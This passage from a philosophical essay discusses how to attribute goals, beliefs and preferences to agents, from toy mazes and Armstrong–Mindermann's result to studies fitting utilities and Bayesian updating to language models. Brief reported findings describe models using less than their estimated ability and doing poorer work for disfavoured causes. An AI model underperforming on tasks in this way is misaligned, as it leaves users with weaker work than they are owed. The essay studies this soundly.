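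Suppose the blob never moves faster than 2 cm a second, and the scientist knows from the release settings that the ball will come out on the left. Three seconds into the trial, the blob has two seconds left to reach the left-hand chute, so it is probably within 4 cm of it. The midline is 5 cm from that chute, so the blob should already be on the left. The scientist has predicted the blob's position at three seconds from where it will be at five, without knowing anything about how it works inside. McGregor and Chrisley think that explaining behaviour by a goal has this structure.

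Attributing beliefs to the blob becomes useful once the scientist also knows what can affect it. Suppose a hidden gate sends the ball to the right at the last moment, and no information about the gate can reach the blob in time. She should expect the blob to go left, where the ball *would* have come out. An ordinary observer would say that the blob wants to be under the ball and falsely believes the ball will come out on the left. Nobody could make this prediction using the utility function that rewards whatever the blob in fact does.

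### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They start with two sets of models. A device model specifies how a system reacts to its input, while an agent model specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. They give each set a probability of one half, watch what the system does, and use Bayes' rule to find the probability that it is an agent.

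Their tests use a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. The penalty in the table is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each set of models gave to the whole path, so a lower penalty means a better prediction.

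| What the triangle did | Device penalty | Agent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

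A difference of 6.85, as for the magenta balloon, means odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The method also classifies the slow journey to the blue balloon as an agent's, so it allows for agents that make mistakes. For the triangle that switched balloons, Orseau and colleagues used agent models that can change goals. Without goal changes, the agent penalty was 92.1, and the method would have favoured the device models.

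The random path shows that the method can favour one set of models even when both predict badly. It gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but only because the device models did slightly less badly than the other set. Guessing at random among the four directions at every step would have a penalty of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower than either set achieved.

### Four goals or seventy-eight

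The more serious objection is that Orseau and colleagues chose the four goals by hand. Suppose the triangle moves right 19 times along an empty corridor, and at each step no other move would get it to the magenta balloon as quickly. Their formula gives this path a probability of 1/20 if magenta is the goal, so with four equally likely goals the agent models give it about 1/80. The device models give it 1/1,540, because they spread their probability over many possible reactions. The odds are about 19 to 1 that the triangle is an agent, though a toy train would have moved in the same way. With 78 equally likely goals, only one of them in that direction, the device models would have given the path a higher probability than the agent models.

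Orseau and colleagues suggest a more general approach, in which a goal's initial probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. This deals with the twitching robot rather well, because a goal of making 19 particular moves, with four choices each time, takes about 38 bits to describe. Its initial probability is therefore about the same as the probability of guessing all the moves, so a goal invented to fit the behaviour explains it no better than guessing does. Assuming that the robot is indifferent does no better, because every move is then equally good and the model gives each the same probability. "Reach the magenta balloon" is a useful explanation because it is short and predicts many moves.

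But the lengths depend on the language we use to describe goals. Devices also need a similar penalty. A general computer program can include instructions for working out what an agent would do, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a slightly longer description. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising devices for slow computation as well. That could make everything look like an agent, so they suggest an extra penalty for goals too. These adjustments may be sensible, but the answer depends heavily on choices the observer makes beforehand.

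The agent models also assume that mistakes are random and that the triangle knows its way around the maze. But a boy who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger makes systematic mistakes. Someone who walks briskly to the wrong end of the maze because she was told the balloon was there would look like a poor agent, although her behaviour is easy to explain. The tests leave out beliefs, which Dennett's stance attributes along with goals.

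### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) introduces a score for how well a particular goal explains a system's policy. For each average level of success the system could have at that goal, we find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents that pursue the goal with every degree of competence. We then pick the policy that best predicts the system's behaviour, and the score is how much better it predicts that behaviour than random guessing does.

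Take a mouse in a maze with two arms. Cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and the mouse can smell which. The most random policy that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time is to go towards it with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. If the goal is cheese, the scores in bits are:

| Mouse | Score |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.28 |
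| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1 |

Complete indifference always scores 0, since it gives no reason to expect one action rather than another. But the goal of turning left would score 1 for the mouse that always turns left. The score measures only how well a proposed goal fits, so we still need a reason to take some goals more seriously than others.

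The mouse that avoids cheese scores as highly as the one that always finds it, because the levels of success include the lowest. This is partly reasonable, since the mouse's behaviour does depend on where the cheese is. But the score can't be used to distinguish a mouse that likes cheese from one that hates it.

In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues estimated how well language models could do on a whole task from how they did on its parts, then measured how much of that ability the models used. Most models did worse than the estimate. The researchers knew the goal because they had put it in the instructions, which someone interpreting people or animals can't do.

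### Someone who always chooses the worst

A mouse that avoids cheese might hate cheese and be good at getting what it wants, or it might love cheese and be perfectly bad at getting it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2017) divides an explanation of behaviour into a reward, which measures how good each outcome is, and a planner, which turns a reward into a policy. If we don't know how rational someone is, we have to infer both.

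Suppose we know everything about when a woman would take her umbrella. All these pairs produce exactly the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best act | She dislikes getting wet |
| Chooses the worst act | She likes getting wet |
| Takes an umbrella in certain situations, whatever the reward | She doesn't care about anything |
| Chooses the best act | She wants to do exactly what she does |

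Observing her for longer won't help, because both pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair, as Occam's razor suggests, doesn't work either. We can turn a computer program for the first pair into one for the second by adding a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner, so the second program is at most a few symbols longer.

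The last two pairs are harder to exclude. Her behaviour can be worked out from any pair, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The last two contain little more than that description, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. A realistic account that separates what a person values from her forgetfulness, her bad arithmetic and her reaction to vivid descriptions contains more information, so it will probably be longer.

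This generalises the question about the Allais choices. We can explain someone's preference for the certain million through her reward, as caution or fear of regret, or through her planner, as a mistake. Her behaviour is the same either way, so we need something other than her behaviour to choose between the two explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that we need "normative assumptions", which we can't derive from observing behaviour. For example, we might assume that a choice people sincerely regret was probably a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck made a similar assumption when they let people revise their choices. Lewis's principles of humanity are also assumptions of this kind, and he would have readily admitted that they don't follow from simplicity alone.

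Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that a parallel argument would create a problem for physics. We explain the universe by laws and initial conditions, and in principle we could put everything into either one. Yet physicists seem able to tell laws from initial conditions. This makes me doubt that the realistic account of a person must be more complex than its rivals, but it doesn't show that the realistic account is simpler. Physicists may also be relying on more than simplicity.

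An interpreter can also consider many people together, which resembles Lewis's advice to find the scheme that works best for a person's kind. A planner that explains a whole town can't just list when one woman takes her umbrella. It has to turn different rewards into different behaviour, so that a man who likes walking in the rain leaves his umbrella at home. This requirement counts against the third pair. It doesn't count against the second, because we can add the two minus signs for everyone in town.

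Looking inside her head might not help with the minus signs either. Suppose we found a brain state that varies with how wet each option would leave her, and a process that picks the option with the lowest value. We could call the state a dislike and the process sensible, or call the state a liking and the process perverse, and both descriptions would fit the wiring equally well.

I think a definition is the right answer here. Part of what we mean by wanting to get wet is being inclined to do things we expect to make us wet. Someone can fail to act on a desire through fear, forgetfulness or bad arithmetic, but a state that *always* led people away from rain would not be a desire for rain. This definition excludes the planner that chooses the worst act, and it requires far less than expected-utility maximisation. It doesn't settle whether the woman forgot her umbrella this morning or left it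 behind because of an interview, so an interpreter still has to ask her or see whether she goes back for it.

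## Language models: choices and probabilities that are partly consistent

Researchers can ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, the same question a thousand times and get a fresh answer each time, because a new conversation normally starts without any memory of earlier ones. An interpreter can't do this with a woman who left her umbrella at home, because she would remember being asked why. Researchers can also inspect everything that happens inside the program, but they still disagree about whether it believes or wants anything.

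A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. They usually then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant.

### From text to beliefs and desires

Davidson and Dennett are interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, the system need not be conscious or intelligent, and no part of it has to correspond to a particular belief. They argue that if this view is correct, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

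They compare it with the idea that a model is like a library, which passes on what people have written without thinking. That idea explains how a model's new sentence about Shakespeare can be about Shakespeare, since the name comes from people who were writing about him. But models also invent names for new things, and such a name can't have inherited its reference from the training text because nobody has used it for that thing before. An intention to name the thing would explain the reference.

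In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply interpretationism to language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. In 2023, Park and colleagues placed about 25 of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked them what activities they would like and used their suggestions. Apart from the goal, these conversations have little in common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable interpretationist theory attributes beliefs and desires to language agents.

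That seems right about the theories, although Smallville is an unusually easy case, because the programmers had written the goal down in English.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, and consider separately whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They draw five conditions for representation from the philosophical literature and argue that language models meet all of them. The conditions are that a system's internal states carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, support sensible reasoning, have a structure that matches what they represent, and result from something like natural selection.

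One of their examples is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A second program could work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers left out of the training all games that began with one particular move of the four possible, the model did equally well on those games, so it had not simply memorised games.

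Beliefs and desires have to guide action, so representing a board is not enough for a model to have them. Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of such guidance in agents that write software, since these agents divide a task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, many agents keep no memories between sessions, and a small change in wording can change what a model does. The first seems a weak objection, since employees also get many of their goals from someone else. Goldstein and Levinstein regard such instability as potentially the most serious threat, and leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

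### Whether the answers mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no literal meaning. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intentions determine whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Any word could have meant something else, so they think meaningful speech always requires intentions, though these may be implicit. They argue that models lack the right kind of intentions because models learn only to predict pieces of text. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers for both kinds of bat.

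That is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the model then repeatedly revises the numbers for each word using the words before it, so the numbers for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that any such set of numbers has many possible interpretations. But the states of Karl's brain also have many possible interpretations, and Lewis responded by looking for the best one.

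Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that models can borrow the meanings of words from the people who wrote the training text. Someone who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because she got his name from people who used it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. An interpretationist would decide whether a model has such an intention by asking whether attributing one helps explain what the model writes. Hattiangadi is unlikely to accept that test, because she and Stefánsson have argued that Karla's choices don't determine her beliefs and desires.

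An experimenter can study choices without assuming that they mean anything, as psychologists do with pigeons. But a language model that chooses $3,000 over a car receives neither the money nor the car, whereas a pigeon that pecks the right key gets food, and Davidson's students played for real money.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used choices like this to measure what models seem to value. They wrote 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid strike. They showed a model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer with one letter. They usually asked each question ten times, then swapped the order of the outcomes and asked again.

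Since the answers vary, Mazeika and colleagues let the utility of each outcome vary randomly around an average. If μ is the average and σ² the variance, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its average. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit some of the choices, and the researchers then check how well these predict the others.

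Larger and more capable models chose more consistently. They were more decisive, fitted utilities predicted their choices better, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its prizes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle of preferences. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

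Mazeika and colleagues report testing 23 models, though their list has 33. The list contains GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, and various sizes of Llama 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, Qwen 1.5 and 2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. All of these models are now old.

Davidson and Marschak's students produced cycles about 10 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show that the models were more consistent than the students. The students chose between bets of fairly similar value, whereas the models compared options that differed much more in value, such as kayaks and asteroids, which makes it easier to be consistent.

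### $3,000 or a car

Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. It therefore chose the money in one order and the car in the other. All five responses to the forgotten umbrella are available here:

| Response | What it would mean here | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Redescribe the options | Answering "A" is itself slightly better than answering "B" | It answers "A" whenever two outcomes are close in value |
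| Revise the attributed desires | It is indifferent between $3,000 and a car | A little more money makes it choose the money in both orders |
| Record a mistake | It lost track of which letter stood for which outcome | It changes one answer when it has room to reason, and keeps to the change |
| Change the rule | It answers "A" unless B is better by some margin | It also answers "A" in both orders when the sum is $3,500 |
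| Withdraw the claim that it is an agent | The outcomes make no difference to its answers | It still answers "A" in both orders when the sum is $1,000 or $10,000 |

Mazeika and colleagues ran the last test. GPT-4o chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, whichever option was listed first, so the outcomes did affect its choices. They conclude that it was indifferent between the car and $3,000, and that always answering A is how it expresses indifference when it has to choose. Treating such answers as ties also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices in a wide range of models.

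This is good evidence for something like indifference, but $3,500 would be a more demanding test than $10,000. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders, it might have a preferential gap, like the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. It might also be following the rule in the table, or slightly prefer the letter A. The last two explanations predict the same answers, so here too we couldn't tell by observing more choices whether to redescribe the options or change the rule.

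Under either explanation, averaging over the two orders turns weak preferences into ties but never reverses a preference. Such order effects therefore make the fitted utilities less precise but do not undermine them.

### Changes of format and small improvements

The effects of other changes are harder to remove by averaging. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that reversing the order of a survey's answer scale, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its label, changed the cultural values that models expressed, often by more than one standard deviation among people. If a format pushes answers in one direction, repeating the question in that format doesn't remove that bias. Researchers can average over several formats, but the result then depends on which ones they include.

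Mazeika and colleagues had checked for this by translating their questions, rewording them, changing the labels and adding typos. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes. But when the outcomes being compared are very different, the correlation can be high even if the utilities of similar outcomes change a lot relative to one another.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked at small differences. They wrote seven versions of an outcome, each better than the last, and had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. As the versions improve, a model should never choose them less often over the same statement. The researchers did this for 100 outcomes. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model passed, with and without time to reason before answering:

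| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 | – |

When the researchers showed models two versions of the same outcome, the models chose the better one 97 per cent of the time. A model's preferences might still form a cycle if it preferred the better version to the worse one, the worse one to some other statement, and that statement to the better version.

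The test is strict, because one reversal in six steps is enough to fail. A model with an independent 92 per cent chance of getting each step right would pass only 61 per cent of the time, close to the average of 59.5 per cent. Models can also pass by always choosing the other statement. Ajayi and colleagues note that the results for Opus 4.6 changed little from one version to the next, so its high score may partly reflect comparisons in which the improvements made no difference.

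Even so, the failures depended partly on the topic. With reasoning, models passed 89 per cent of the time on outcomes about lives and species, but 39 per cent on personal freedom and 43 per cent on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may reproduce disagreements in their training text. They also found no clear improvement with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4. But developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to study.

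Knowing how good a version was still helped to predict held-out choices. The fitted utilities therefore seem to describe models' broad preferences fairly well, but we can't rely on them to rank similar outcomes.

### A change of task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task affected their choices far more than rewording the question did.

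In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models which of two countries was, for example, cooler or more democratic. They compared every pair of tasks for each model and each of six questions, and found a significant difference in 37 per cent of the comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and the small Llama model was the least.

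In another experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad order of the utilities stayed much the same. But the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would give up roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. A change of that size would turn a ratio of 10 to 1 into 4 to 1 or 25 to 1, so we shouldn't treat such a figure as a fixed property of a model.

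These differences need not be inconsistencies. A speechwriter may praise different countries for different clients without changing her mind, and choosing what a video script should include differs from choosing what should happen. It is reasonable to treat the options as different in each setting, but then answers in one setting are weak evidence about answers in another.

### Preferences that don't motivate

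Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They used DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Utilities fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won.

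Other language models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Excluding ties, they preferred the work done for the higher-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the models doing the work were explicitly told to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time, so those models could have done better.

This may be because the differences in utility were small. Three of the four groups of outcomes were about saving lives, such as in different countries or among members of different religions, and someone can prefer one good cause to another and write equally well for both. Another explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, in which case an expected-utility maximiser would ignore the promise too. This seems less likely because they did worse work for harmful causes than with no sponsor, so they didn't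 ignore promises altogether. The experiment still shows that being able to predict a model's forced choices accurately may not help much in predicting how it will carry out a task.

### Whether models follow Bayes' rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models trained only to predict text. They measured the odds a model assigned to the sentence "My favourite author is" ending with Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. They then added evidence, such as a remark that the speaker preferred reading social observers, and measured the odds again. They calculated the likelihood ratio from the probabilities the model assigned to the same remark after each author's name. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence should multiply the odds by exactly this ratio.

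They compared the changes in 6,460 cases. A correlation of 1 would mean that the actual changes were perfectly proportional to the required ones, and a slope of 1 that they were also the right size on average. These are the results for the largest model of each family in their main comparison:

| Model | Correlation | Slope | Effect of evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
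| GPT-2 (1.6 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 2.1 |
| Pythia (12 billion) | 0.68 | 0.40 | × 2.5 |
| Falcon 3 (10 billion) | 0.69 | 0.35 | × 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.74 | 0.46 | × 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (15 billion) | 0.74 | 0.48 | × 3.0 |

Larger models generally did better, but all of them changed their probabilities too little. Edwards's students made a similar mistake, and seemed to raise each likelihood ratio to a power below one. If they treated 70–30 bags as 55–45, that power was about 0.24.

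The method may partly explain the low slopes. The probability of an exact phrase is only a rough measure of how strong the model takes the evidence to be, and random errors in the required change lower the slope even if the model updates correctly. The probabilities are also about what a speaker will write next, so it isn't obvious that they are the model's credences about anything else.

*BASIL* (2025) avoids this question by using "belief" only for the probability a model gives when asked. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies Imran and colleagues' measure separately to what models state and to what researchers can read from the models' internal activity. An interpreter needs to know whether the stated and internal results agree before treating a stated probability as the one that guides a model's choices.

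Like the movement test, another test relies on the fact that someone who conditionalises can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average. Suppose a model has seen six heads in ten tosses of a coin and gives the next toss a 0.6 chance of heads. If we let it generate further tosses according to its own predictions, its later predictions should still average 0.6 over many runs. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Fabian Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that the models they tested violated this condition.

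Recent models do much better at Bayesian updating when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models play a version of Twenty Questions about animals. They also had models classify imaginary proteins from the results of imaginary experiments, so the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Models generally violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, but when modern models could reason, they calculated the correct probabilities exactly in the simpler protein problems and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also write and run programs, they closely approximated answers that no formula gives exactly.

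This counts against saying that language models can't update correctly, but it doesn't show that they conditionalise whenever they learn something. Edwards wanted experts to judge each piece of evidence and a computer to combine their judgements, and a model that runs a program does both. To predict what such a model will do, an interpreter has to know whether it will run the program and whether it will act on the result.

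### The network, the character or the conversation

We usually know whose beliefs we are trying to find out when we study a person, but with a language model we might be interpreting the trained network, the character it presents, or a single conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation mainly concern the network, and questions about action mainly concern the chatbot that developers build from it.

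The network probably doesn't have one set of desires, because it can play characters with very different preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to the results. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Combining these utilities wouldn't tell us what the network desires, just as combining the opinions of an actor's characters wouldn't tell us what the actor thinks.

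We could instead interpret the assistant that the network normally presents. Some of the consistency may come from the training that produces this character. GLM-4.5 passed the test of improving outcomes 10 per cent of the time before this training and 71 to 80 per cent of the time after it. But the comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had to infer the earlier version's choices from the probabilities it gave to each answer. Trhlik and colleagues' results also suggest that the assistant's preferences depend on what it is doing.

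Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that instability would be less of a problem if each conversation were a separate agent. One may want to win at chess and another to write a good poem. Work by Filbry and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities both in one conversation and in separate ones, shows why this matters for credences. Suppose exactly one of two things will happen, and a model gives one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. A bookmaker could sell it bets on both for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1. If the answers came from separate agents, their disagreement doesn't make either of them irrational.

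One conversation usually contains too few choices to identify anyone's utilities. Lewis's treatment of the defective calculator suggests a way to use other conversations as well. We can look for the interpretation that works best across conversations of the same kind and apply it to this one, allowing for occasional malfunctions. Conversations about writing a video script may have to count as a different kind from those where the model gives medical advice.

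Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's agents are another possibility, because they keep their goals and memories in files from one day to the next. If an agent reads its old plans and continues with them, it makes sense to treat it as the same agent, even if each step runs the network afresh.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. This could explain why its answers vary, but we would have to say in advance what will please each user, because otherwise the goal would fit any answer.

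GPT-4o's answers about the car came from separate conversations. If each conversation is a separate agent, one agent chose the money and another chose the car, so neither contradicted itself. If both questions were in the same conversation, GPT-4o would see its first answer and might repeat it to stay consistent. An interpreter could avoid this within one long conversation by looking for cycles without repeating a pair, as Davidson and Marschak did with their students.
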